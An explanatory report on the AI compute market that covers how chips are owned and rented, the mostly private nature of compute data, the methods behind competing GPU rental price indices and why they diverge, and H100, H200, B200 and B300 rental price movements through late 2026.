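# Public information about AI compute supply: price indices, prediction markets and disclosure of hardware capacity

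## What AI compute is, how it is bought, and what is kept private

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. In commerce, the term also means rented access to that capacity. Almost all AI compute comes from specialised chips. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells graphics processing units (GPUs), as does its smaller rival AMD. Google, Amazon and Huawei have their own AI chips, called TPU, Trainium and Ascend respectively.

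Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing capacity equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which drove the surge in AI hardware in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public figures on AI hardware, produces many of the counts available to outsiders. No public register lists the chips, their owners or what users pay for them.

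### From the factory to the user

An AI chip starts as part of a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a manufacturer prints processor circuits. Analysts often estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers. In a packaging process called CoWoS, TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that the wafer is complete about ten weeks before the chip is sold and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale.

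Not every finished chip sells immediately. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods, not all of which were AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers still waiting for export approval.

Chips also take time to go into use after they are sold. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers rather than the one that will run them. The assembler builds the chips into servers and ships these to a data centre, where the operator mounts them in racks and connects them to cooling, the network and electricity. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first income. By late 2025 it said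 the gap was a matter of weeks.

AI chips are used for two broad jobs, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using large amounts of data, while inference runs the finished model to answer users. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, R&D took the larger share.

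### Units, and a conversion

Rental prices are usually quoted per GPU-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a typical price for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, renting a thousand chips for a year costs about $20.6 million.

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. A plain count of FLOP measures how much work a job took, and the count for a whole training run is that model's training compute:

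training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds of running × fraction of the peak actually achieved

Fleets mix chips of very different speeds, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit rate. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, so real performance may differ.

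Electricity gives another way to measure a fleet. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment in a data centre, excluding cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its data on GPU clusters give this formula for peak demand:

facility power = power rating of one chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

System overhead covers the processors, switches and storage around the AI chips. Its value in the notes is 1.82, based on the specifications of an Nvidia H100 server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power used by its IT equipment.

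A chart in *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists the H100 at 700 watts, so 100,000 H100s need 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Multiplying by 1.82 gives an IT power of about 127 megawatts. Total facility power is 20 to 50 percent above IT power at the large sites that Epoch AI follows, so the whole facility would need roughly 153 to 191 megawatts. The processing rate is 100,000 H100-equivalents by definition, and about 43,500 TPUv7s would match it.

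Power capacity can also be converted into computing capacity, but only by assuming which chips the data centres contain. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, less than an actual H100 needs with its share of the server, because most of OpenAI's estimated capacity was by then in newer Nvidia chips that do more work per watt.

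### Owning, contracting and renting

Most AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Analysts usually also include Meta, and sometimes Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They rent some of it to outside customers, give some to their own AI laboratories, and use the rest for products such as search and ad selection. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear how much goes to each use.

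Ownership can also be unclear. A data centre developer or a group of outside investors may own part of a site through a joint venture, and a company that owns its chips outright may have pledged them as collateral for debt.

The best-known AI developers mostly do not own the chips they use. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the exception among independent developers because it owned most of its compute. In 2026, however, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

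Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* gives the fullest public description of how they sell. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, is a semiconductor research firm that also arranges rentals between AI developers and neoclouds, so it has a stake in the market it describes.

The largest deals, known as offtakes, run for four or five years and are mostly for AI laboratories. One offtake may cover 50 or 100 megawatts, which SemiAnalysis equates to about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Offtakes usually have take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays the agreed price however little of the capacity it uses, according to a Contrary Research study of neocloud finance. This guaranteed revenue persuades lenders to fund the hardware. Often a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to a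 laboratory. The neocloud can then borrow against the hyperscaler's stronger credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue.

A wider group of customers signs contracts of three months to three years. Smaller laboratories and companies that build AI products mostly take terms of one to three years. Customers outside AI development also sign one-year contracts, as do large buyers that have run short of compute. These contracts and the offtakes are both reserved rental, in which the customer commits for months or years. Buyer and seller negotiate the price and seldom publish it.

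The rest is rented short-term. This is often capacity a provider has left over, though many providers, including Runpod and Lambda, have built successful businesses on it. On-demand customers rent as needed at a posted price. Spot customers pay a varying price and accept that the provider may interrupt them. Both suit short experiments and sudden peaks in use. Providers tend to keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods and change them abruptly when too many chips are idle or none are free, so the share of chips in use changes well before the price does.

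### How much never reaches an open market

There is no official figure for the proportion of compute transactions that take place at disclosed prices. Hyperscalers own 71 percent of compute but rent much of it out, so their ownership share doesn't show this proportion. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked the public for the figure in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that private two-party agreements account for most of the economic value.

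Epoch AI's numbers still allow a rough estimate. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so roughly an eighth of the world total stayed inside the company. Meta, which had no cloud division, owned about another tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic, which get most of their compute through negotiated deals with cloud companies, used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation. These shares add up to close to 40 percent, but the total is only approximate because it mixes shares of chips sold with shares of chips running. It also leaves out the internal use of Microsoft and Amazon and the private contracts of every other customer, so the true figure is probably a good deal higher.

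### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

*Chips sold* are the closest to public knowledge. Nvidia publishes its data-centre revenue every quarter, but not how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Nvidia sales splits the revenue by model, mostly using the company's earnings commentary, then converts it to units using reported and estimated prices. The buyers are harder to identify. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI relies on analysts to divide that half among the hyperscalers.

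*Chips installed*, or the installed stock, are all the AI chips in place and usable at a given time, whether or not they are rented out. No company or government publishes the total. Outsiders estimate it from the sales figure by allowing for a delay between delivery and operation. The delay they choose matters a lot because the stock is growing so fast. If chips take one quarter to start operating, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were installed by then. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were.

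*Chips powered* are those drawing electricity at a given moment. A site's IT power limits how many can run at once, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years in units of power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For most other fleets, analysts must estimate capacity from spending, press reports or the buildings.

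Data on *chips rented out* is almost entirely private. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because customers reach many clusters remotely through cloud services. A tally of rental contracts could also count the same chip twice, since Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, and some tenants have begun to sublet parts of their clusters. Some capacity fits neither column well, such as the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own cloud customers. Counting these might raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent.

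*Chips devoted to one training run* are far fewer than the chips in a developer's whole fleet. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. The run that produces a released model is also only the last step of its development. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists what comes before it: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. The evidence for the claim in that title covers three companies. The research spending figures for two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, come from the documents they filed to list their shares in Hong Kong.

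### Why so much stays private

Information about compute stays private partly because nobody has to disclose it. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes Ty Greenberg of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, who says that no rule requires companies to report physical compute transactions and that no public dataset of them therefore exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have.

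The motives for secrecy mostly have to be inferred from how the market works. A neocloud that negotiates every contract separately can charge an urgent customer more than a patient one, and a published price would give every later customer a figure to bargain from. A large buyer with a good price also has reason to keep it private, since its supplier may not want to offer others the same terms. Developers have a different reason to keep their capacity private, because a rival who knew how many chips a developer had, and when the next batch would start up, could guess at the size and timing of that developer's next model. Owners may also prefer not to disclose where very expensive equipment is located.

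The remaining public evidence falls into the categories below. None of it is a direct count of the chips rented out or of the chips used in a single training run.

| Public evidence | Quantity it measures |
|---|---|
| Rental price indices | Price of a GPU-hour, for a given chip and length of rental |
| Futures and forward curves | Price agreed today for GPU-hours at later dates |
| Prediction markets | Traders' odds on a stated event, such as a rental price passing a set level |
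| Chipmakers' accounts | Revenue and, with assumed prices, chips sold |
| Accounts of cloud companies and AI developers | Spending on chips and rental; occasionally power capacity |
| Legally required reports | Whatever the rule specifies, such as compute spending in a share-listing document |
| Satellite images and permits | IT power at a site and, with assumptions about the hardware, chips installed |

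## How GPU rental price indices are built and why they disagree

A GPU rental price index uses a stated rule to combine many rental prices for one chip into a single number. Several companies publish one for the H100, and their numbers can differ widely on the same day, largely because they measure different kinds of rental. Four companies have disclosed enough about their methods to compare them. Silicon Data, a New York company founded in 2024, launched a daily H100 index in May 2025. Ornn, a start-up that also matches buyers and sellers of GPU time, publishes the Ornn Compute Price Index. SemiAnalysis has two H100 series, a monthly one for one-year contracts and an hourly "composite". CF Benchmarks, a London company that administers financial benchmarks, drafted its method in July 2026.

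### Collecting prices

Posted prices are the easiest to collect, because a program can read them from a provider's website or API. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on research software that includes a survey of H100 rental costs, found on-demand rates of $1.99 to $3.49 per GPU-hour at RunPod in September 2026. Microsoft's Azure charged $6.98 and Amazon's AWS the equivalent of $6.88. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) uses only posted prices. It takes them from RunPod, the marketplace Vast.ai, and 13 smaller clouds whose prices it collects through one intermediary, Shadeform.

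Customers may not actually pay the prices that providers post. SemiAnalysis argues that posted prices often move only after the contract market has moved, and that most rentals run for six months or more at prices that never appear online. SemiAnalysis sells contract data, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but its dashboard gives some support. The price table beside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026. A provider with no free chips can still post a price, and the CF Benchmarks draft includes no explicit test of whether a customer could rent the machine at that moment.

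Ornn says that its GPU rental price index uses completed trades rather than offers. In a statement reproduced in Markets Media's *ICE, Ornn to Offer GPU Compute Futures* (2026), Ornn and the exchange operator ICE call the index the first in compute to use only "printed transactions", meaning trades on record. Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* likewise contrasts "real trades" with scraped offers and surveys. Completed trades are better evidence of prices than offers are, but an index publisher sees only the trades that reach it, and these are unlikely to include many privately negotiated contracts. Neither document names the venues that supply the trades or gives their number.

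Surveys cover private contracts. Each month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers what H100 contracts cost, and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Its headline figure matches the midpoint of that range. The figure was $1.70 for October 2025, when the range was $1.45 to $1.95, and $2.35 for March 2026, when the range was $2.00 to $2.70. Surveys are slow, and respondents may slant their answers. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transaction data, including data from some deals it arranged itself.

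### Making quotes comparable

Sellers quote prices in different units. AWS rents H100s only in machines of eight, at $55.04 an hour, so the $6.88 above is that price divided by eight. Chinese sellers often quote a whole machine by the month. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* converts a monthly quote of 43,000 yuan for a machine with Nvidia's H20 chips into about 7.47 yuan per card-hour, which implies eight cards and a month of 720 hours. The futures contract planned by the Chicago exchange company CME Group counts a month as 730 hours, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). With a 730-hour month, the same quote comes to 7.36 yuan.

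Two H100s at the same price per hour may also be different products. The SXM version sits on a board that links it at high speed to other GPUs, while the PCIe version is a card for an ordinary server slot. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* describes a buyer of the related H200 chip who accepts only the SXM version. Region and the network between machines affect the price too.

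A publisher can deal with these differences by narrowing what it collects or by adjusting the prices. CF Benchmarks narrows its collection to on-demand rentals of the SXM version and leaves out hyperscalers, but it doesn't correct for region or network. According to its launch announcement, Silicon Data (2025) adjusts 3.5 million price points from a variety of rental platforms to standardise them for chip subtype, location and platform-specific conditions. The announcement doesn't give the size of any adjustment, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a day's index value comes from market prices and how much from the adjustments.

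Contract length is the hardest difference to adjust for, because the discount for commitment changes. In the last quarter of 2024, the middle of the range in the SemiAnalysis table was $3.00 for on-demand H100s and $2.00 for one-year contracts, so a publisher could have estimated on-demand prices by multiplying one-year prices by 1.5. By April 2026, Silicon Data (2026) reported that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rental and sometimes cost more. For the $2.35 contract of March 2026, the old multiplier gives an on-demand price of about $3.53, whereas Silicon Data's finding implies a price close to $2.35.

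### Weighting, with a worked example

Official statisticians weight prices by quantity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes its Producer Price Index, in concept, with a modified Laspeyres formula:

index = (sum of Q × current price) ÷ (sum of Q × comparison price) × 100

Q is the quantity of each good that producers shipped in a base period. Q stays fixed, so the index moves only when prices do. GPU indices cannot use such quantities for the whole market because nobody publishes how many GPU-hours customers rent on each set of terms. Index publishers must choose a substitute, and their choice greatly affects the resulting index.

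This example uses five quotes for an H100. The AWS price, the RunPod price (the top of its range) and the one-year price come from the figures above. The other two prices and all the quantities are invented.

| Quote | Price per GPU-hour | Chips rented |
|---|---|---|
| Spot rental on a marketplace | $1.80 | 100 |
| One-year contract with a neocloud | $2.35 | 4,000 |
| Six-month contract with a neocloud | $2.70 | 400 |
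| On-demand at RunPod | $3.49 | 200 |
| On-demand at AWS | $6.88 | 100 |

The simple mean is $3.44. The median, the middle of the five quotes when sorted by price, is $2.70. The volume-weighted average is $2.51, found by multiplying each price by its number of chips, adding the results and dividing by the total of 4,800 chips. The mean is 37 percent higher than the volume-weighted average, although every price is correct.

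The rules also respond differently to the same event. If the one-year price rises by 10 percent and nothing else changes, the volume-weighted average rises by almost 8 percent, the mean rises by a little over 1 percent, and the median does not change. If AWS drops out, the mean falls by a quarter, to about $2.59, even though no seller has cut a price.

Volume weighting can also mislead when the quantities are allowed to vary, because the average can change even if no price does. Suppose the one-year contracts shrink from 4,000 chips to 2,000 at unchanged prices. The average rises from $2.51 to $2.62 because these cheaper contracts now count for less. The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index* describes an Ornn index of this type, which divides the total dollars paid for AI tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) by the total tokens bought. The article's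 author helped form Ornn and advises it. Ornn's public description of its GPU index doesn't specify whether it works the same way.

Indices also differ in how they treat hyperscalers, whose posted prices are much higher than other providers'. *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, an unsigned reference guide that favours Silicon Data, puts the H100 at about $2.60 at neoclouds and $7.40 at hyperscalers, and describes separate series for the two. Pulse, a small index publisher, also does not blend them, arguing that hyperscaler prices cover additional services and reliability. SemiAnalysis blends them in its composite and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, but does not disclose the weights. The weighting may explain why the composite was $3.91 in the last quarter of 2024, when SemiAnalysis' own range for on-demand rental was $2.85 to $3.15.

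CF Benchmarks gives every quote equal weight, so a provider with many listings counts for more than one with few. The number of quotes is a weak substitute for volume, because the machines on offer in a marketplace are probably the ones that nobody is renting, and a provider's share of the quotes may therefore grow as its business shrinks. The draft caps each provider at 25 percent of the weight and spreads the excess over the others in proportion to their quotes. It does this only once, so another provider can end up above the cap, at least when the panel is small. With five providers that supply 60, 24, 8, 4 and 4 quotes, the largest provider's weight falls from 60 to 25 percent, and the second-largest's rises from 24 to 45 percent.

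### Bad prices and missing prices

Some prices are errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, and others are genuine but belong to a different market. Shanghai Metals Market found a university charging 1.2 yuan per card-hour for a chip that a commercial platform rented out at 1.92. It attributed the gap to subsidy and cost structure and advised against comparing the two prices. A reporter made that judgement, but an automated index needs a threshold for excluding such prices.

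The CF Benchmarks draft uses two tests to exclude providers with outlying prices. Each hour, it averages each provider's quotes and drops any provider whose average has moved by more than 33 percent since its last accepted value. It then drops any provider whose average is more than 60 percent away from the median of the remaining providers' averages. An excluded provider returns once its average is within 30 percent of the median.

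These rules catch typing errors, but they can also suppress real changes, since on-demand prices tend to move in jumps. If the median is $2.60 and a provider raises its price from $2.50 to $3.50, the first filter excludes it because of the 40 percent rise. Its price is then 35 percent above the median, so it remains excluded until other sellers raise their prices or it lowers its own. In a sudden shortage, the index would lose the sellers that raise prices most. If fewer than five providers pass the filters, the index repeats its previous value. SemiAnalysis also caps each step to reject implausible jumps, but doesn't publish the cap.

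An index also needs a rule for missing data, or it would jump whenever a source went offline, as the mean did in the example without AWS. Both publishers carry a provider's last price forward, CF Benchmarks for up to 24 hours and SemiAnalysis for a "limited window". CF Benchmarks gets prices for 13 of its 15 providers through Shadeform. If that connection failed for more than a day, CF Benchmarks would fall below its minimum of five providers and repeat an old price until the connection returned. SemiAnalysis also has to combine an hourly feed with a monthly survey. It phases in each new survey result, so a sharp change in contract prices shows up in the composite gradually.

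### Who publishes the indices, and what outsiders can check

Every publisher has some stake in the market it measures. The trading firms DRW and Jump Trading led Silicon Data's $4.7 million seed round, according to AIM Research's *Silicon Data’s Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable*. A joint fund of Valor Equity Partners and Atreides Management has since invested $30.5 million, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. CME Group (2026) still named DRW as a backer when it announced futures on Silicon Data's indices. A trading firm that owns part of an index company may also trade contracts whose payout depends on the index. In its favour, Silicon Data doesn't broker compute, as *Compute Crunch?* also notes.

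Ornn's conflict of interest is more direct because it runs a compute exchange and also produces the price index, so it can earn money from activity in the market whose price it publishes. Its co-founder Wayne Nelms discussed the company's market-making plans in an interview with theCUBE. Newcomer reports that a16z crypto, an arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), led Ornn's $33 million seed round. In October 2026, a16z published Ornn's figures as a sign of strong demand for older chips. None of this shows that anyone has manipulated the figures, but it makes outside checks more valuable, and these are mostly not possible.

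| Index | Prices it uses | Rule for combining them | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data H100 | Rental-platform prices from around 100 sources | Adjusts for chip type, location and platform; weights undisclosed | Published values |
| Ornn H100 | Completed trades, by its own account | Not set out on its website | Published values |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Prices from clouds, marketplaces and resellers, plus a contract survey for the H100 | Weighted mean that favours hyperscalers | Published values and an outline of the method |
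| SemiAnalysis one-year H100 | Monthly survey of more than 100 participants | Range from 25th to 75th percentile | Published range |
| CF Benchmarks H100 | On-demand prices from 15 named providers | Mean of all quotes, with a cap per provider | Providers, formulas and thresholds |

Only the CF Benchmarks rules are complete enough for an outsider with access to the same data feeds to rebuild the index, but they are also the least settled. Although the document has a version number and a date, its disclaimer describes it as a draft for internal discussion that the company's oversight body has not approved. The document leaves the ticker blank and doesn't name the company's owner. CF Benchmarks hopes the index will be used in tradable products, so it too would gain if compute derivatives became widely traded.

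Sources differ on what data Silicon Data collects. Its distribution partner dxFeed describes "transactional data across hyperscalers", on-premise clusters and several regions. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes the indices behind its planned futures as on-demand rental prices from neoclouds, excluding hyperscalers, and the unsigned guide refers to rental listings. The scope may have changed between these descriptions. CME Group's description is the most reliable for the series its contracts will use, but it doesn't specify whether the prices are posted or paid.

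Formal benchmark standards could help somewhat. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* reports that Compute Desk, a rival whose index underlies another planned futures contract, follows the Benchmarks Regulation and the principles of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. These rules mainly govern how an administrator documents its method and handles conflicts of interest, and it can comply without publishing the underlying prices.

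### The divergence of May 2026

In May 2026, the apparent trend in H100 rental prices depended on which index was used. Silicon Data's index rose gradually to $2.64, while Ornn's rose sharply before falling back to $2.63. *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index* describes both paths from a Bloomberg chart that Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, posted late that month. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* confirms the sharp rise in Ornn's index, citing Ornn's own data showing a 63 percent increase in a month.

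The height of Ornn's peak is less certain. The guide puts it at about $3.20. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports a record of $2.94 on 25 May, but for an Ornn "derivatives product", whose price may differ from the index. The size of the fall is also disputed, since a drop from $3.20 to $2.63 is 18 percent, while LeoDex reports a pullback of 3 to 9 percent. Semafor's figure of a 63 percent rise is consistent with either peak, because it would lift a price of $1.80 to about $2.94 and a price of $1.96 to about $3.20. Without the daily Ornn values, the evidence supports only a peak of around $3, followed by a fall to $2.63.

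Second-hand reports of this series deserve caution. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) both relay a16z's October post on Ornn's data, but Asianet gives a 35 percent rise in H100 rents since January and the Russian article gives 54 percent. The 54 percent is probably a misreading, because the Russian article's figures for all chips run from 9 to 143 percent, which is exactly the range that Asianet gives for how far rents stood above a model of steady depreciation.

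The guide suggests that the two indices diverged because Ornn's series covers a narrower slice of the market or lets outliers through. That is plausible, because a handful of urgent buyers can move the average when few trades take place. But the steadiness of Silicon Data's series doesn't prove that it is accurate. If its inputs are mostly posted prices, it would stay flat through a short shortage because sellers had not yet changed their price lists. Both indices could then be correct, with Ornn's showing a real spike in spot trades and Silicon Data's showing unchanged list prices. The return to nearly the same level is equally consistent with a brief squeeze in spot rentals and with noise in a thin sample. The number of trades behind each day's Ornn value would help distinguish these explanations.

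Indices for the B200, Nvidia's newer chip, show a similar contrast, although the periods don't match exactly. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported that Ornn's B200 index rose 114 percent in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95. According to the unsigned guide, Silicon Data's B200 index rose 24 percent in March. Someone trying to judge how scarce the chip had become would have reached quite different conclusions from the two indices.

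### When past values change

A publisher that improves its method can leave the old values unchanged, but the series then has a break on the day of the change. Recalculating the old values keeps the series consistent, but copies saved earlier will no longer match the published version.

AI CERTs' *Cloud Computing Gets Transparent With Silicon Data GPU Index* reports that Silicon Data changed its method on 3 December 2025, which altered several months of past values. AI CERTs, which sells training certificates, gives no source and doesn't say which months changed or by how much, so the claim needs confirmation from Silicon Data. If the report is right, figures quoted before that date, such as the $2.36 average for June 2025 that AI CERTs cites, may not match the series Silicon Data sells today. It is therefore safest to record the date a value was downloaded as well as the date it refers to.

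The SemiAnalysis dashboard now shows a composite index in the column that an earlier version labeled "Spot Selected Index". The new name implies that the index now includes contract prices. The earlier version showed $2.82 for March 2026 and the later one shows $2.80, a difference that a mid-month reading would explain. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 while the one-year contract price rose by 38 percent. Either contract prices have little weight in the composite, or the table's older values date from before they were included. The published method doesn't make clear which explanation is right.

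### Which rentals each index represents

The CF Benchmarks index would measure the asking price for renting one H100 on demand from a neocloud or through a marketplace. It would include only one of the five quotes in the worked example, RunPod's $3.49. Silicon Data's H100 index, as CME Group describes it, covers the same segment but uses more sources and undisclosed adjustments.

Ornn's index covers short-term spot deals on the venues Ornn can see. In the example, that is the $1.80 quote, provided a trade took place. The index should react fastest to a sudden shortage, but it is the least useful guide to what a company with a signed contract pays.

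The $2.35 quote comes from the SemiAnalysis one-year series, which represents contracts negotiated by smaller laboratories and other mid-sized buyers. The SemiAnalysis composite mixes hyperscaler and neocloud prices with a survey of contracts, so it doesn't match any single buyer's position. It is more useful as a rough market price level than as an estimate of what a particular buyer will pay.

The largest deals, the offtakes, have no free index at all. SemiAnalysis sells its figures for four- and five-year terms to subscribers.

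## What rental prices have shown about chip supply and demand

Even a perfect price index would not show why a price had moved, because rents rise both when customers want more chips and when owners have fewer to offer.

### Separating supply from demand

In a hypothetical market, customers want 150,000 chips minus 25,000 for every dollar of the hourly price, and owners offer 50,000 chips plus 25,000 for every dollar. The price settles at $2.00, where customers want 100,000 chips and owners offer the same number. Each change in the table raises the price to $2.40.

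| Change | New price | Chips rented |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want 20,000 more chips at every price | $2.40 | 110,000 |
| Owners offer 20,000 fewer chips at every price | $2.40 | 90,000 |
| Customers want 40,000 more and owners offer 20,000 more | $2.40 | 130,000 |

The price shows only that demand grew relative to supply. The number of chips rented shows whether demand or supply changed. The bottom row is closest to the real market, because the stock of AI chips grows every quarter. A supply shortage usually means that new chips arrived more slowly than buyers expected, even though the total still rose.

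Nobody publishes the number of chips rented, so analysts use substitutes. The nearest is utilisation, the share of available chips that customers are renting. It tends to rise with the price when demand grows, but it also rises when owners cut prices to fill idle machines. Friedman's *Three GPU Markets, Three Volatility Regimes* compares utilisation with volatility, which measures how much prices swing but not whether they are rising or falling. The paper treats high utilisation as a moderate sign of stress in the H100 market. For the older A100, where supply responds more easily, it treats high utilisation only as a sign that the chips are doing more work. Utilisation stops being useful once customers have rented every chip, because it cannot go any higher.

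Delivery times lengthen when orders pile up or when factories fall behind, so they are hard to interpret without a count of the chips delivered. Contract terms are better evidence of how long a shortage will last, since a buyer who accepts a three-year minimum probably doesn't expect chips to be cheap next year.

Prices of other chips can help to identify a delay in one chip model. If only the newest chip is late, customers rent older ones instead, and rents for those rise even though total demand is unchanged. A forum post at CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, suggests also looking at the price of AI tokens. If tokens get cheaper while GPU forward prices hold steady, the lower token prices are probably attracting enough extra use to keep chips scarce. If both fall, demand may be weakening.

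### Rents from 2024 to December 2026

H100 rents reached about $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex, which cites no index for the figure. They then fell for most of two years. Between the last quarter of 2024 and October 2025, the midpoint of the SemiAnalysis range dropped from $3.00 to $2.60 for on-demand rental and from $2.00 to $1.70 for one-year contracts. Most observers expected the decline to continue because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, were arriving in large numbers and did the same work more cheaply than its Hopper chips, the H100 and H200.

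The one-year H100 rental price rose by 38 percent to $2.35 in March 2026. Almost all of the increase came in the two months after January, when the midpoint was still $1.78. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips to rent, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to start before August or September, and some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays's summary, *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*.

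Other published figures for 2026 mostly cover short-term rental. The Next Web's *ICE plans compute futures contracts* and Tunguz give spot prices from Ornn. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports prices from Silicon Data's on-demand indices. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quotes an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building a compute exchange, but does not specify the type of rental.

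| Chip | Index and rental type | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, model unspecified | Ornn, spot | $2.75 in mid-February 2026, $4.08 in mid-April |
| B200 | Ornn, spot | $2.31 in early March 2026, $4.95 about six weeks later |
| H100 | Silicon Data, on-demand | Just under $2 in January 2026, $2.64 in late May, nearly $3 in early August |
| B200 | Silicon Data, on-demand | Just under $5 in January 2026, $5.50 to $5.80 in early August |
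| B300 | Liquid Compute, type unspecified | $4.55 in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026, $7.19 in late November |

Silicon Data's H100 values from before 2026 may not be comparable with these. In December 2025, the company announced a "historical recalibration" of its H100 and A100 indices (Silicon Data, 2025), which supports the AI CERTs report that past values were revised.

The 48 percent rise in Blackwell spot prices between February and April depends heavily on the starting date. If the chip is the B200, its price fell 16 percent by early March and then rose 77 percent by mid-April. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* also describes a weak first quarter in Ornn's data, with H100 and B200 rents at one point about 23 percent below their January level. Ornn's spot prices were therefore falling during some of the weeks when SemiAnalysis found contract prices soaring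 and on-demand chips sold out.

Carmen Li, the head of Silicon Data, partly supports SemiAnalysis. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, she says that neoclouds' on-demand prices had risen 15 to 20 percent across all GPUs since January, while hyperscaler prices had stayed fairly stable. The shortage may have first affected customers who needed guaranteed capacity, and not reached the spot trades that Ornn sees until April. It is also possible that Ornn's early figures rest on too few trades to show the market's direction.

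Ornn's H200 rental price jumped in late May, briefly fell by about a quarter, and then rose again into October. B200 spot rents were flat in early August, according to *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026). By October, the H200 cost 160 percent more to rent than in January, the B200 120 percent more and the H100 35 percent more, according to Ornn figures reported by Asianet Newsable.

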